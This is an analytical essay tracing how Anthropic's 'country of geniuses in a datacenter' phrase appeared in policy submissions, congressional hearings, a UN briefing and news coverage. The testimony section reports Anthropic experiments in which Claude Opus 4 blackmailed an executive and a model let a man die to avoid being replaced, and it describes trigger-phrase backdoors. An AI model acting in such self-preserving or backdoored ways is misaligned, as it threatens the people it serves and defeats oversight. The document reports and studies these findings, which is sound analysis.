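The submission contains six groups of requests. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether each would still make sense if powerful AI took, say, another fifteen years to arrive.

| Request | Main reason given | Does it depend on powerful AI arriving soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of models for national security dangers | Models were already getting better at helping with bioweapons | No |
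| Tighter export controls on chips and some models | To slow adversaries and keep a durable US lead | Largely |
| Better security at AI companies | Theft could undo the export controls | Partly |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Training one leading model would need about 5 gigawatts by then | It depends on rapid growth in AI |
| AI assistance throughout the federal government | Productivity and better public services | No |
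| Better economic data | AI would transform the economy | No |

**Testing.** Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the government's small testing body in the Department of Commerce. It also wanted national security evaluations from NIST (the federal standards agency), secure computers to run them and a team of specialists. These requests rest on what models could do in early 2025, so someone who doubts the "country of geniuses" prediction could support all of them. Anthropic wrote that the law should require testing if evidence showed critical risks, but that the government first needed the means to collect that evidence. By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* described these as some of his strongest calls yet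 for regulation.

The value of export controls depends much more on when a country of geniuses appears. Besides the H20 ban, Anthropic wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. For a middle group of countries, orders of up to 1,700 H100 chips, or about $40 million, could go through without review. Anthropic wanted that limit lowered, and it asked for more money for enforcement. Controls like these delay China. If a country of geniuses appears within two or three years, a delay of that length could decide who has one first, as Amodei had argued in the DeepSeek essay. If it takes fifteen years, China will have had that time to improve its own chips, and the same controls will have achieved much less.

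To improve security at AI companies, Anthropic wanted secret communication channels with the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new standards for protecting datacenters. It valued individual AI systems of the time in the high billions of dollars, so they were worth protecting even if highly agentic models were not close. Studying such models makes more sense if they are close.

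Fifty gigawatts of power is roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Anthropic scaled up its estimate for one model to cover all the leading developers, then added the electricity needed to run finished models for customers. The calculation assumes that companies will keep building much larger models, which they might do for years without reaching Nobel level. But if growth slowed, a 2027 target would prove a very expensive mistake. The phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" doesn't appear in this chapter, though it would have helped here too, since running millions of copies takes a lot of electricity.

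To increase government adoption of AI, Anthropic proposed that the government find every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and give them AI help with it. Its examples were tax processing, veterans' healthcare and the Social Security backlog. A model that was good at paperwork would be enough for this, so the proposal does not depend on AI reaching the level of a "country of geniuses".

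Economic monitoring is the only request that Anthropic introduced with the phrase, and it is among the cheapest requests and the easiest to defend without the phrase. Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask about AI in its surveys of businesses and of how people spend their time, and the White House to track whether investment in computing power is correlated with economic growth. These data would be useful whether AI changed work slowly, quickly or hardly at all. Only the suggestion that Congress and the agencies examine the tax base assumes a much larger change. Export controls, the request whose urgency depends most on the forecast, are in a chapter that doesn't use the phrase.

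Anthropic had a commercial interest in several of these requests. More electricity would make it easier to train models, federal adoption could bring in customers, and export controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Testing, however, would cost the company money, or at least take time. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the requests wrong, but an official might reasonably have asked for evidence beyond the company's own forecast before building power stations because of it.

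### New Delhi and Canberra

On 19 February 2026, Amodei spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that included Paris. Infinity Compliance's *Dario Amodei bets big on India* (2026) reports that he told heads of state and business leaders that "we're increasingly close to a country of geniuses in the data centre". According to AI Spectrum India's *Dario Amodei at AI India Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he explained the phrase as coordinated AI agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. This one-sentence explanation restored most of what the White House submission had left out, and it conveyed why he says "country" better than the formal definition given to OSTP.

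The benefits Amodei described also suited India, the host country. According to Business Today's *AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence In ‘Few Years’* (2026), he spoke of curing diseases, improving agriculture and lifting billions of people out of poverty, and he also gave warnings. The risk claim therefore came elsewhere in the speech. It was more natural to pair the phrase with an opportunity claim here, since India could expect to gain from cheap expertise in medicine and farming, and Amodei was addressing it as a partner.

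Business Today's *Dario Amodei On Why India Matters Most In The AI Era* (2026) reports that he also used the visit to announce a new office in Bengaluru and partnerships with Indian companies, including the large IT services firm Infosys. He said that India could set standards for the global South in education, digital infrastructure and regional languages, and he asked it to cooperate on AI safety. That cooperation becomes more urgent if the forecast is right, but the Bengaluru office could pay for itself with ordinary AI products even if the forecast is wrong.

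In Canberra, also in 2026, Amodei met the Australian prime minister and treasurer and spoke to about 150 people at Parliament House. Capital Brief's *Mr Amodei goes to Canberra* leads with his warnings that AI could upend labour markets, strengthen cyberattacks and arrive faster than governments could handle, and with his insistence that democracies must win the race to build it. These are risk claims about the economy and misuse, followed by a rivalry claim. There is no confirmed use of the phrase in the speech, so the speech counts at most as an echo. Amodei was less sure what to ask for than in Washington: "So we have to act, but we're not sure how to act."

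### The Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Amodei briefed the UN Security Council by video link at a meeting that France had convened on the safety risks of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, quotes him as saying that AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now writes most of the code at Anthropic. She then paraphrases his forecast that progress at this pace would produce the country of geniuses in a year or two, or even sooner. Her headline summary also attributes the forecast to him. He therefore very probably used the phrase, but his exact wording is uncertain because she paraphrased him.

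The two main risks in Amodei's briefing to the UN Security Council were misuse, for example by terrorists making biological weapons, and models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. In Stanciuc's report, both come shortly after the phrase. Loss of control had almost vanished from the 2025 submission. Amodei also described AI as the most important security issue in the world, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

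Two other news reports, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), quote Amodei's statement that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" but don't mention geniuses or a datacenter. The statement was short and clear enough to make the news without the metaphor.

Amodei asked the Council to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models and, as Hürriyet Daily News reports, better ways to verify compliance and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Most of these measures would make sense even for the models of 2026. Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.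 The forecast mainly affects how much time the Council has, since global testing standards could easily take more than two years to negotiate.

Some of the other speakers objected to the way AI companies talk. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, complained of "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery", according to dpa-AFX. He was talking about public reactions to a cyberattack that AI agents had carried out on his company, but his description also fits "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" fairly well. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, which he said resulted from their own choices. His argument is a serious objection to the DeepSeek essay, where Amodei treats the contest with China as one the United States can win or lose but not call off.

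The American government wanted less than Amodei did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected a global regulatory scheme and told the Council to share "best practices to build domestic capacity", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Federal testing capacity, which Anthropic had requested in 2025, would fit that position much better than binding international rules.

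### The date and the standard

Each forecast below is from Amodei or Anthropic.

| Text | When powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek essay, January 2025 | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| White House submission, March 2025 | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| New Delhi speech, February 2026 | "Increasingly close" |
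| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | One or two years, maybe less |

The latest plausible date in the first forecast was the end of 2027, nearly three years away. Twenty months later, the latest plausible date was September 2028, two years away. The longest plausible wait had therefore shortened by only about a year, although a country of geniuses that appeared in 2027 would still fit every row.

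Anthropic has also described the predicted level of capability in different ways. The submission describes AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The DeepSeek essay describes AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, and the Paris statement compares AI to a new state populated by "highly intelligent people". AI Spectrum India reports that in New Delhi Amodei spoke of models that may surpass most humans at most tasks, which is a much lower standard than matching Nobel Prize winners. An official checking whether the forecast came true would first have to decide which standard to use.

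## The phrase in congressional testimony

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee had already made rivalry the theme by titling the hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Clark's written statement, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), made two main points: the United States can win the race to build powerful AI, but winning isn't enough because "we have to get safety right".

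### A definition without the list

Clark defined powerful AI as systems that "represent a major advancement beyond today's capabilities", and added that it was useful to think of them as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He listed no specific properties, whereas Amodei's 2024 essay listed six and Anthropic's March 2025 submission listed four. "Major advancement" could describe almost any new model a company announced, so the "country of geniuses" phrase had to convey nearly all of the claim about capability. It did so fairly well, but the members didn't learn that the systems would work for weeks without help, or much faster than people.

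In the next sentence, Clark said that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". "Buildable" is a cautious word because it means only that somebody could build such AI by then. He then said that America was well placed to build it but had to deal with its risks. Clark therefore mentioned safety two sentences before the phrase and risks two sentences after it, but in neither place did he say what might go wrong. By the test, the risk claim is elsewhere in the document.

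Clark then turned to the rivalry claim, which he discussed at more length. An immigrant who had become an American citizen a few years earlier, he argued that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, and that AI from authoritarian countries would be "imbued with authoritarianism" whatever its engineers wanted. His worry about the values inside the models led him to the same conclusion about chips that Amodei had reached in the DeepSeek essay, where Amodei had worried mainly about which country would have more chips and a stronger army.

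He then said that AI was as much a proliferation problem, in which dangerous technology could spread, as a contest between great powers. He gave two reasons, misuse and accidents. On misuse, he said that a model that gets better at science also gets better at its dangerous parts, just as a good biologist could make a biological weapon. Anthropic had found that testing and controls could reduce this danger in its own models. He said DeepSeek's models had the same dangers without the controls.

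### The blackmail experiment

As an example of an accident, Clark described a blackmail experiment of the kind that Amodei later cited in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude threatened to reveal the affair, and Clark described this as an attempt to preserve itself. He said other companies' models did the same.

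Clark added that this was an extreme experimental situation and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. But he didn't say how often it occurred in the experiment, and "some scenarios" could mean a few per cent or nearly all of them.

Clark ended the passage by saying of this kind of risk that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". This turned a claim about risk into one about rivalry with China, and the experiment only partly supports it. The model that attempted blackmail was American. Clark had evidence that American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, which is an advantage, but this doesn't show that they can manage it.

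Even so, an Anthropic document for Washington now gave accidents their own heading, whereas the March submission had barely mentioned them. The company also had a story about accidents that a legislator could follow without a technical background.

Clark made three requests:

1. Congress should maintain and strengthen the export controls on advanced chips.
2. The government should pay for more testing of AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The tests should cover national security dangers and also "further afield risks like the blackmail example".
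3. Federal agencies should adopt AI faster, especially the intelligence agencies.

The experiment directly supports the second of the three requests, while the phrase supports none in particular. The date that follows the phrase makes all three more urgent.

An addendum to the statement contains better evidence about how close a country of geniuses might be. Anthropic had tested how much various models could speed up the training of another AI model. DeepSeek's original R1 achieved a median speedup of 0.4%, and the version from May 2025 achieved 8.5%. Claude Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, achieved 26.25%. Claude Opus 4 reached 200%, and an experienced human engineer reached 400%. This was a single task, Anthropic designed and scored it, and half the speedup of one good engineer is far below the level of a Nobel Prize winner. But the rise from 26.25% to 200% took only about seven months. That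 fact is far more useful for judging the forecast than a metaphor, but nobody mentioned it at the hearing.

The addendum also complicates the contrast with China. On 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, the newer R1 refused to answer 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The Claude models were more cautious, but they refused only about half of the questions. In a separate evaluation of designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the newer R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. The higher-scoring model was American, so the safeguards on American models mattered more than Clark's brief remarks on misuse suggested.

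### Three uses in 100 minutes

The official transcript is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). In it, the word "geniuses" occurs three times in 100 minutes, always from a witness. (A search for Amodei's one-word "datacenter" finds nothing, because the stenographer wrote "data center" and once heard "a country of geniuses and a data center".)

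Clark used the phrase first, in his opening statement. His written text puts it in quotation marks, but aloud he said only that it was useful to think of powerful AI as "like a country of geniuses". He didn't name Amodei. A listener who had never heard the phrase would have taken it for Clark's own, so the spoken version is closer to adopting the phrase than quoting it.

Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, credited the phrase to "my friend Jack", apparently meaning Clark. Congressman Seth Moulton had asked what an international agreement on military AI should cover. Beall answered that a country full of geniuses might invent "all manner of new ballistic missile capabilities" or missile defences, and upset the military balance around the world. This is the only one of the three uses that includes a specific danger in the same sentence. It also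 shows that a speaker can quite easily use the phrase to introduce a claim about risk by saying what the geniuses are working on.

Clark used the phrase again when Congresswoman Jill Tokuda asked whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they rely on. He said that if systems like a country of geniuses arrived, people should look "with fresh eyes" at the technology and the changes it might be causing in society, but he didn't say whether those changes would be good or bad.

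### What the members asked about

Members talked about rogue AI without being prompted by the phrase. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in his opening statement, before Clark had spoken. He said it showed humanity fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", and called that army a form of artificial general intelligence. He immediately turned to rivalry with China, which he said was trying to dominate this technology and would use it for surveillance and repression. A minute later he returned to the systems themselves, saying that nobody should release such AI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. He was working on a bill to require this.

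Krishnamoorthi raised an experiment that Anthropic had published the week before. Researchers had told an AI named Alex that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it, and had then given it the opportunity to let Kyle die. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark answered "Correct" after saying that the company puts its models into extreme situations to study them.

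Congressman Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, quoted a description of the blackmail from Clark's newsletter. He said he was disturbed by the idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data, and asked whether he should worry. Clark told him not to, because AI companies study this behaviour, publish the research and increasingly work on it with the government. Clark also said severe risks could come from Chinese models, where nobody would know about such behaviour.

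Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown something close to this. Developers can train a model to seem harmless until a particular word or phrase makes it do something else, such as write insecure code. Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for this behavior, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better.

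Dunn had a point, since publishing an experiment reveals the behaviour but doesn't stop it. The blogger Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed that companies should publish such research but criticised Clark for using it as reassurance. He thought Clark had said many helpful things but repeatedly held back what members needed to hear. His post quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence that Congress had held. Zvi was less impressed, because most of the talk was about beating China.

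Congressman Nathaniel Moran asked about the prospect of AI systems soon doing their own research and development in ways people can't always control. The addendum had numbers on almost exactly this, but Clark went back to the experiment and told Moran that nobody would want an AI system "that very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. This was probably a better answer for a five-minute exchange, and it connected a laboratory result to the danger Moran had raised.

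### Whether the experiment did the work

A simple reading of these exchanges is that Congress got its expectations of how capable AI would be, and how soon, from the phrase, and its fears from the blackmail experiment. The part about fears is mostly right. Of the 14 members who asked questions, two brought up experiments in which a model had harmed or threatened someone, and none brought up the country of geniuses. When Moran asked about automated research, Clark himself brought up the experiment rather than the phrase.

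However, Dunn had read about the blackmail in a newsletter, and Krishnamoorthi used a different experiment from the one in Clark's statement. The members therefore learned of the experiments at least partly through Anthropic's publications and Clark's own writing, and might have raised them even if Clark had left the blackmail out of his testimony. There were other sources of alarm too. Krishnamoorthi had his film, and Beall warned in his opening statement that people could lose control of superintelligence. Tokuda later cited Beall when she called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats.

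The first half of the reading is weaker. No member asked what a country of geniuses could do or how anyone would recognise one. The date in Clark's opening came right after the phrase, but the two had little connection in the rest of the hearing.

| Occasion | When Clark expected powerful AI | With the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 | Yes |
| Answer to Darin LaHood | In about 18 months, at the end of 2026 | No |
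| Answer to Seth Moulton | In "single-digit years" | No |
| Answer to Jill Tokuda | In "several years" | Yes |
| Answer to Ro Khanna | End of 2026 or early 2027 | No |

Clark told Tokuda that the conversation about changes in society would be needed in three or four years. He may have meant some time after the systems arrived, but a listener could easily have concluded that a country of geniuses was due around 2029.

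The plain dates had more practical use. LaHood and Moulton asked about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the House expected to vote on within days. Clark wanted a federal framework, but he told Moulton that without one, states should stay free to legislate because there was so little time to act. Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification. Clark thought it was too early because nobody had agreed on the tests, but he wanted standard national security tests within a year so that they would be ready before powerful AI arrived.

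The members' silence about geniuses may not mean much. Krishnamoorthi brought posters and video clips, and Dunn brought a quotation, so they had clearly planned their questions before Clark spoke. A phrase that most of the members were hearing for the first time was unlikely to change those plans.

The better evidence comes from members who responded to what Clark had just said. Congressman Dusty Johnson told him that "we have to get safety right" and asked how much this would slow the country down. Clark compared safety to airbags and seat belts, which had helped carmakers sell more cars. Moran said that one of the things Clark had called "absolutely most important" was that America needs to win the race. He left out the second half of Clark's statement, that winning isn't sufficient. Both members took up Clark's main points, which he had stated first and in ordinary words.

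Clark gave jobs less attention than Amodei had in Paris. When Shontel Brown and Khanna asked about employment, Clark said that AI mostly made workers more productive at present, and recommended collecting more data. He acknowledged that there would be "other impacts" in future. Beall said that people might become not just unemployed but "unemployable".

### Later witnesses

Anthropic's next statement to Congress on China didn't contain the phrase. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, wrote the statement for a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee hearing on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) predicted that companies would build powerful AI "during this Administration", as Anthropic had told the White House in March. He didn't define "powerful AI". He asked the senators to remember above all that access to advanced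 chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up.

Chhabra's most concrete claim about risk, on page 10 of his testimony, concerns cyberattacks. In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. It believed with high confidence that they were working for the Chinese state. The AI did about 80–90% of the tactical work by itself and sent thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Chhabra wrote that attackers could now use such systems "to do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers".

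This echoes part of Amodei's claim, since it describes machines that replace a group of skilled people and work faster than they could, but it describes something that had already happened. It also involved both risk and rivalry, because the attackers were Chinese and the tool was American. Unlike with the blackmail experiment, its relevance to a hearing about China was clear without further explanation.

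Anthropic returned to the House because of the same incident. On 26 November, three Republican chairmen asked the company to testify, citing its report on the attack, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared on 17 December. In their opening statements, published in the committee's official record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the chairman Andy Ogles and the senior Democrat Shri Thanedar both warned about faster cyberattacks and China, but neither mentioned a country of geniuses.

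Members concentrated on the espionage report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Ogles told the hearing, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed." He also said he couldn't imagine what the future would look like, although a vivid description of it was available. This hearing is stronger evidence of the influence of a concrete case than the June hearing, because here the case prompted the invitation.

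Witnesses from outside the company made the rivalry case in their own ways. In January, Matt Pottinger, who chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, objected to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026), he asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to imagine selling China the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet, or a prototype fighter jet to copy. He said the chip would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and biological warfare, among other things, all harms that a rival would cause on purpose. He didn't discuss models that act against their makers. He also didn't need a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, because he had already compared the chip to military technology.

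In June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, made a similar argument for export controls to the Senate Banking Committee. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) twice used Mythos, an Anthropic model, as his example of danger, much as Chhabra had used the espionage campaign. He called it a warning of how powerful AI-enabled cyber capabilities might become, and expected "Mythos-like" moments in biology.

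Pottinger and Feith had no particular reason to use Anthropic's vocabulary, so their omission of the phrase means little. Chhabra's omission is more significant because he used his company's term "powerful AI" but left out the metaphor that explained it. Perhaps he thought an attack on 30 organisations would impress senators more.

Feith's figures also bear on Amodei's view, in the DeepSeek essay, that very large-scale smuggling would be hard to hide. Feith cited an independent estimate that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That was roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

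## How the news media used the phrase

Reporters covered Amodei's predictions when he published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, after the Paris summit in February 2025, and again when he published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The first reports were mostly about cures and money, and some left the phrase out. In 2025 and 2026, editors put the phrase in headlines next to a date, a number or a business deal.

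### October 2024: utopia and money

The Verge's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024) covered Amodei's essay without mentioning a country of geniuses. It gives "powerful AI" only as his preferred name for AGI and leaves out his definition. Kylie Robison, who wrote the article, listed what Amodei imagined, including a century of medical progress in a decade and minds uploaded to the cloud. She called the essay a pitch for investors, since Anthropic was reportedly hoping to raise money at a $40 billion valuation. The headline continues "he just needs a few billion dollars first", and an earlier version gave the figure as $7 billion, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO Channels His Inner Altman to Envision AI's Promise* (2024).

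Robison wrote that Amodei's essay mentions alignment once and never mentions safety. That may be right as a word count, but the essay opens with the risks. She also presented one of its few real warnings as a promise, criticising Amodei for claiming that AI might "structurally favor democracy" when he had written that he saw no strong reason to expect this.

Quartz also opened with the fundraising and left out the phrase. But it kept Amodei's condition, "if everything goes right", and quoted him as saying that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. Windows Central, a technology site, was less careful and said he claimed AGI might be a "fireproof way" to alleviate world poverty.

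Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* uses the full phrase and explains it fairly, as millions of models working together, designing and running laboratory experiments. It misstates the speed, changing Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed to "exponentially faster". The article doesn't warn about the systems, and the biggest obstacle it describes is people who refuse to use them.

The first change to the date also came that month, when the host of The Verge's podcast Decoder (2024) said that such a system could arrive "as soon as 2026". Amodei had written that, but the host left out his statement that it could also take much longer.

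### February 2025: how 2030 disappeared

Anthropic's Paris statement said that AI would be "akin to" a new state "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly no later than 2030. The technology site VentureBeat reported this the same day, and Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns* is a blog's copy of that report. The rest of the headline, "AI will match 'country of geniuses' by 2026", omits "possibly" and the later dates.

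The headline drops "in a datacenter". Amodei had used the short form himself, but combining it with the verb "match" changes the meaning. In the statement, the AI systems are the country of geniuses, whereas the headline makes the country a standard for them to reach, which implies that such a group already exists and has been tested.

"Will" has also replaced "possibly" and "akin to," which turns a suggestion about how to think of AI into a forecast.

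The range of dates is narrowest in the headline, which gives only 2026. The first two sentences of the report are more accurate, with "within two years" and then "2026 or 2027". The year 2030 appears only near the end, as Amodei's "latest estimate". The full report includes all the dates, but not how likely he thought each one was.

The verb "warns" makes the headline sound like a claim about risk, but the words after it are about capability. Harms appear only in the body of the article, which mentions misuse by non-state groups and the dangers of autonomous systems.

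AI News' *Anthropic CEO* seems to be a rewrite of the VentureBeat report, since it covers the same topics in the same order and shares several expressions. A note at the end credits ChatGPT with writing support. The headline again says 2026 and the body says 2026 or 2027, but the article omits 2030. It also makes Amodei sound more alarmed by changing VentureBeat's "As Amodei suggests" to "As Amodei warns" in a sentence about the closing window for international rules.

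These changes affect when the forecast can be judged wrong. Read strictly, "by 2026" means before 2026 begins, so the headline's prediction had failed by January 1, 2026. Anthropic's statement can't be proved wrong until the end of 2030, so a reader who remembered only the headline would have judged Amodei wrong five years too early.

Even a short report could keep the range of dates. Yang (2025), in *Anthropic's CEO believes humans will soon create a "nation of geniuses"*, wrote that such a country "may be created" between 2026 and 2030. This treats 2026 and 2030 as about equally likely, which Amodei didn't, but it includes his outer limit. "Nation" in the title probably comes from a translator, since the body uses the original phrase.

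Some reporters changed the audience for Amodei's statement. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* applies his call for "greater focus and urgency" to Europe's plans for AI. Amodei was asking the governments at the summit to show more focus and urgency, above all at the next summit.

### January 2026: brainpower above, threat below

Most headlines about *The Adolescence of Technology* were warnings, such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026).

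Fortune's headline, by contrast, quoted the phrase and then made only a claim about capability: "Every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". A cluster is a large group of connected computers that trains or runs AI models. In the first sentence of the article, however, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that a country of geniuses may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. This sentence combined the phrase with a claim about risk, which almost nobody had done in 2024.

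The headline combines two separate passages. In one, Amodei estimated that by about 2027 a cluster could run millions of copies of a model. In the other, he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The headline applies that imagined population to every real cluster and slightly understates the people's abilities.

Quiroz-Gutierrez makes a smaller error in the article by remarking that Amodei didn't say which threat "from a century ago" he meant. He meant no particular one, since the words come from an imaginary official's report.

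Forty-nine minutes later, Fortune published a second article with a different emphasis. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the essay a must-read, but more for its remedies than its warnings.

Axios, which had an advance copy, used the headline "Anthropic's warning to the world" and included more of the thought experiment than the other outlets. It quoted the passage that begins with "suppose", so readers could see that the question was hypothetical. In its own summary, Axios used firmer language, writing that Amodei believed that within a year or two "we will face the stark reality" of a country of geniuses.

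Axios also changed the definition by making danger part of it. It explained the phrase as machines of Nobel-level ability that can work on their own and produce anything from words and videos to "biological agents or weapons systems". Amodei's own examples in 2024 were theorems and novels.

Newser's *AI Boss Lays Out Our Potentially Catastrophic Future* (2026) summarised the Axios article and, unusually, made the claim milder. It says that Amodei "compares" AI in 2027 to a country of geniuses, which is accurate except that he gave the date as "~2027", meaning about 2027.

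The table compares eight of these reports. "Body" means that the risk claim is in the article but not in the headline.

| Report | Verb for Amodei | What is left of the definition | Date | Risk claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge, October 2024 | "thinks", "envisions" | Nothing | None | Nowhere |
| Quartz, October 2024 | "believes" | Nothing | None | Body, in quotation |
| Sherwood News, October 2024 | "describes" | Millions of fast models working together | None | Nowhere |
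| Kowatek (VentureBeat), February 2025 | "warns" | "Collective intelligence" | 2026 in headline; 2027 and 2030 in body | Body |
| AI News, February 2025 | "warns" (body) | "Collective intelligence" | 2026 in headline; 2027 in body | Body |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, January 2026 | "says", "is urging" | Nobel-level ability, millions of copies, superhuman speed | One to two years; about 2027 | Body, first sentence |
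| Axios, January 2026 | "is warning" | Nobel-level ability, works alone | Within a year or two | Body; headline says only "warning" |
| Newser, January 2026 | "warns" | Tens of millions of superior minds | 2027 | Headline and body |

The later reports include more of the definition and more about the danger. The simplest explanation is that reporters followed the change of tone between Amodei's two essays. But the phrase could still introduce a business story rather than a warning. Less than a month after the January essay, Amodei spoke in New Delhi, and the headline of Hindustan Times' *Country of geniuses in the data centre* (2026) ended with "Dario Amodei bets big on India". The body of the article quotes him on the risks of autonomous behaviour by models, misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement.

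### Amodei's part in the change

Both reporters and Amodei himself turned the comparison into a forecast. He had attached dates to the phrase since January 2025, and by 2026 he was talking about when the country of geniuses would arrive.

In the clearest example, Ma (2026), also writing in Fortune, quoted Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic hadn't signed contracts for $10 trillion of computing power starting in mid-2027. He said that nobody could produce that much, and that a company with such contracts would "go bankrupt" if the country of geniuses "comes in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027".

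Unlike the usual risk claim, this warning is about the systems arriving a year late, which would hurt the company that had paid for the computers. It also gives a better idea of Amodei's confidence than the headlines do. He expected the "country of geniuses" soon enough to plan around it, but he wouldn't risk the company on the exact year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also treated the phrase as a forecast. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he introduced Amodei as someone who thinks the country is "just a few years away". The introduction puts the phrase in quotation marks, but a chapter title in the same episode adopts it without them: "Why can't China and America both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter?" Patel also uses the question to challenge Amodei's claim about rivalry, asking what would be so bad about two such countries.

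### Commentators and critics

Nate Hagens, who usually writes about energy and society, used the short form of the phrase as the title of *A Country of Geniuses* (2026). He called the phrase a useful metaphor and added the number from the thought experiment, making it "a country of 50 million geniuses in a datacenter". He compared the population to Spain's and described the systems as a vast workforce. His version is closer to Amodei's meaning than most of the headlines because he kept both the condition and the comparison, saying that if people build very powerful AI, it will be "like" having such a country.

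A Financial Times interview with Dario Amodei named an owner for the "country of geniuses", which the phrase itself leaves out. In a Spanish version of the interview, Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, the interviewer writes that Amodei imagines the day when Anthropic runs "un país de genios en un centro de datos". The sentence is friendly and goes on to mention enormous consequences for people's lives, but its wording would also suit a critic, because a private company running a country is a strange idea.

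The critics mostly used Amodei's other words against him. In the 2024 essay, he had complained that AI companies can sound like propagandists. Robison quoted the complaint and added that it hadn't stopped Amodei from playing his part. Sherwood News made a similar point in its subheadline, saying he found other AI chiefs too grandiose and then went "pretty big himself". Both criticisms are fair, although Amodei hedged a good deal, as Sherwood News acknowledged.

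Some critics used a god as their metaphor. Decoder's host set out to explain "digital god", and The New Republic later ran the headline *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*. A god suits critics better than a "country of geniuses" because it makes the builder look vain.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave critics another chance to use the phrase. Sherwood News reported that by June 2026 Anthropic was suing the US government because the Pentagon had blacklisted it on national security grounds. An official could have quoted Amodei's own warnings about the country of geniuses and about AI companies to argue that the state rather than a company should control such a system. There is no confirmed example of anyone doing so in the dispute, and anyone who thinks powerful AI is a weapon can make the same argument without the phrase.

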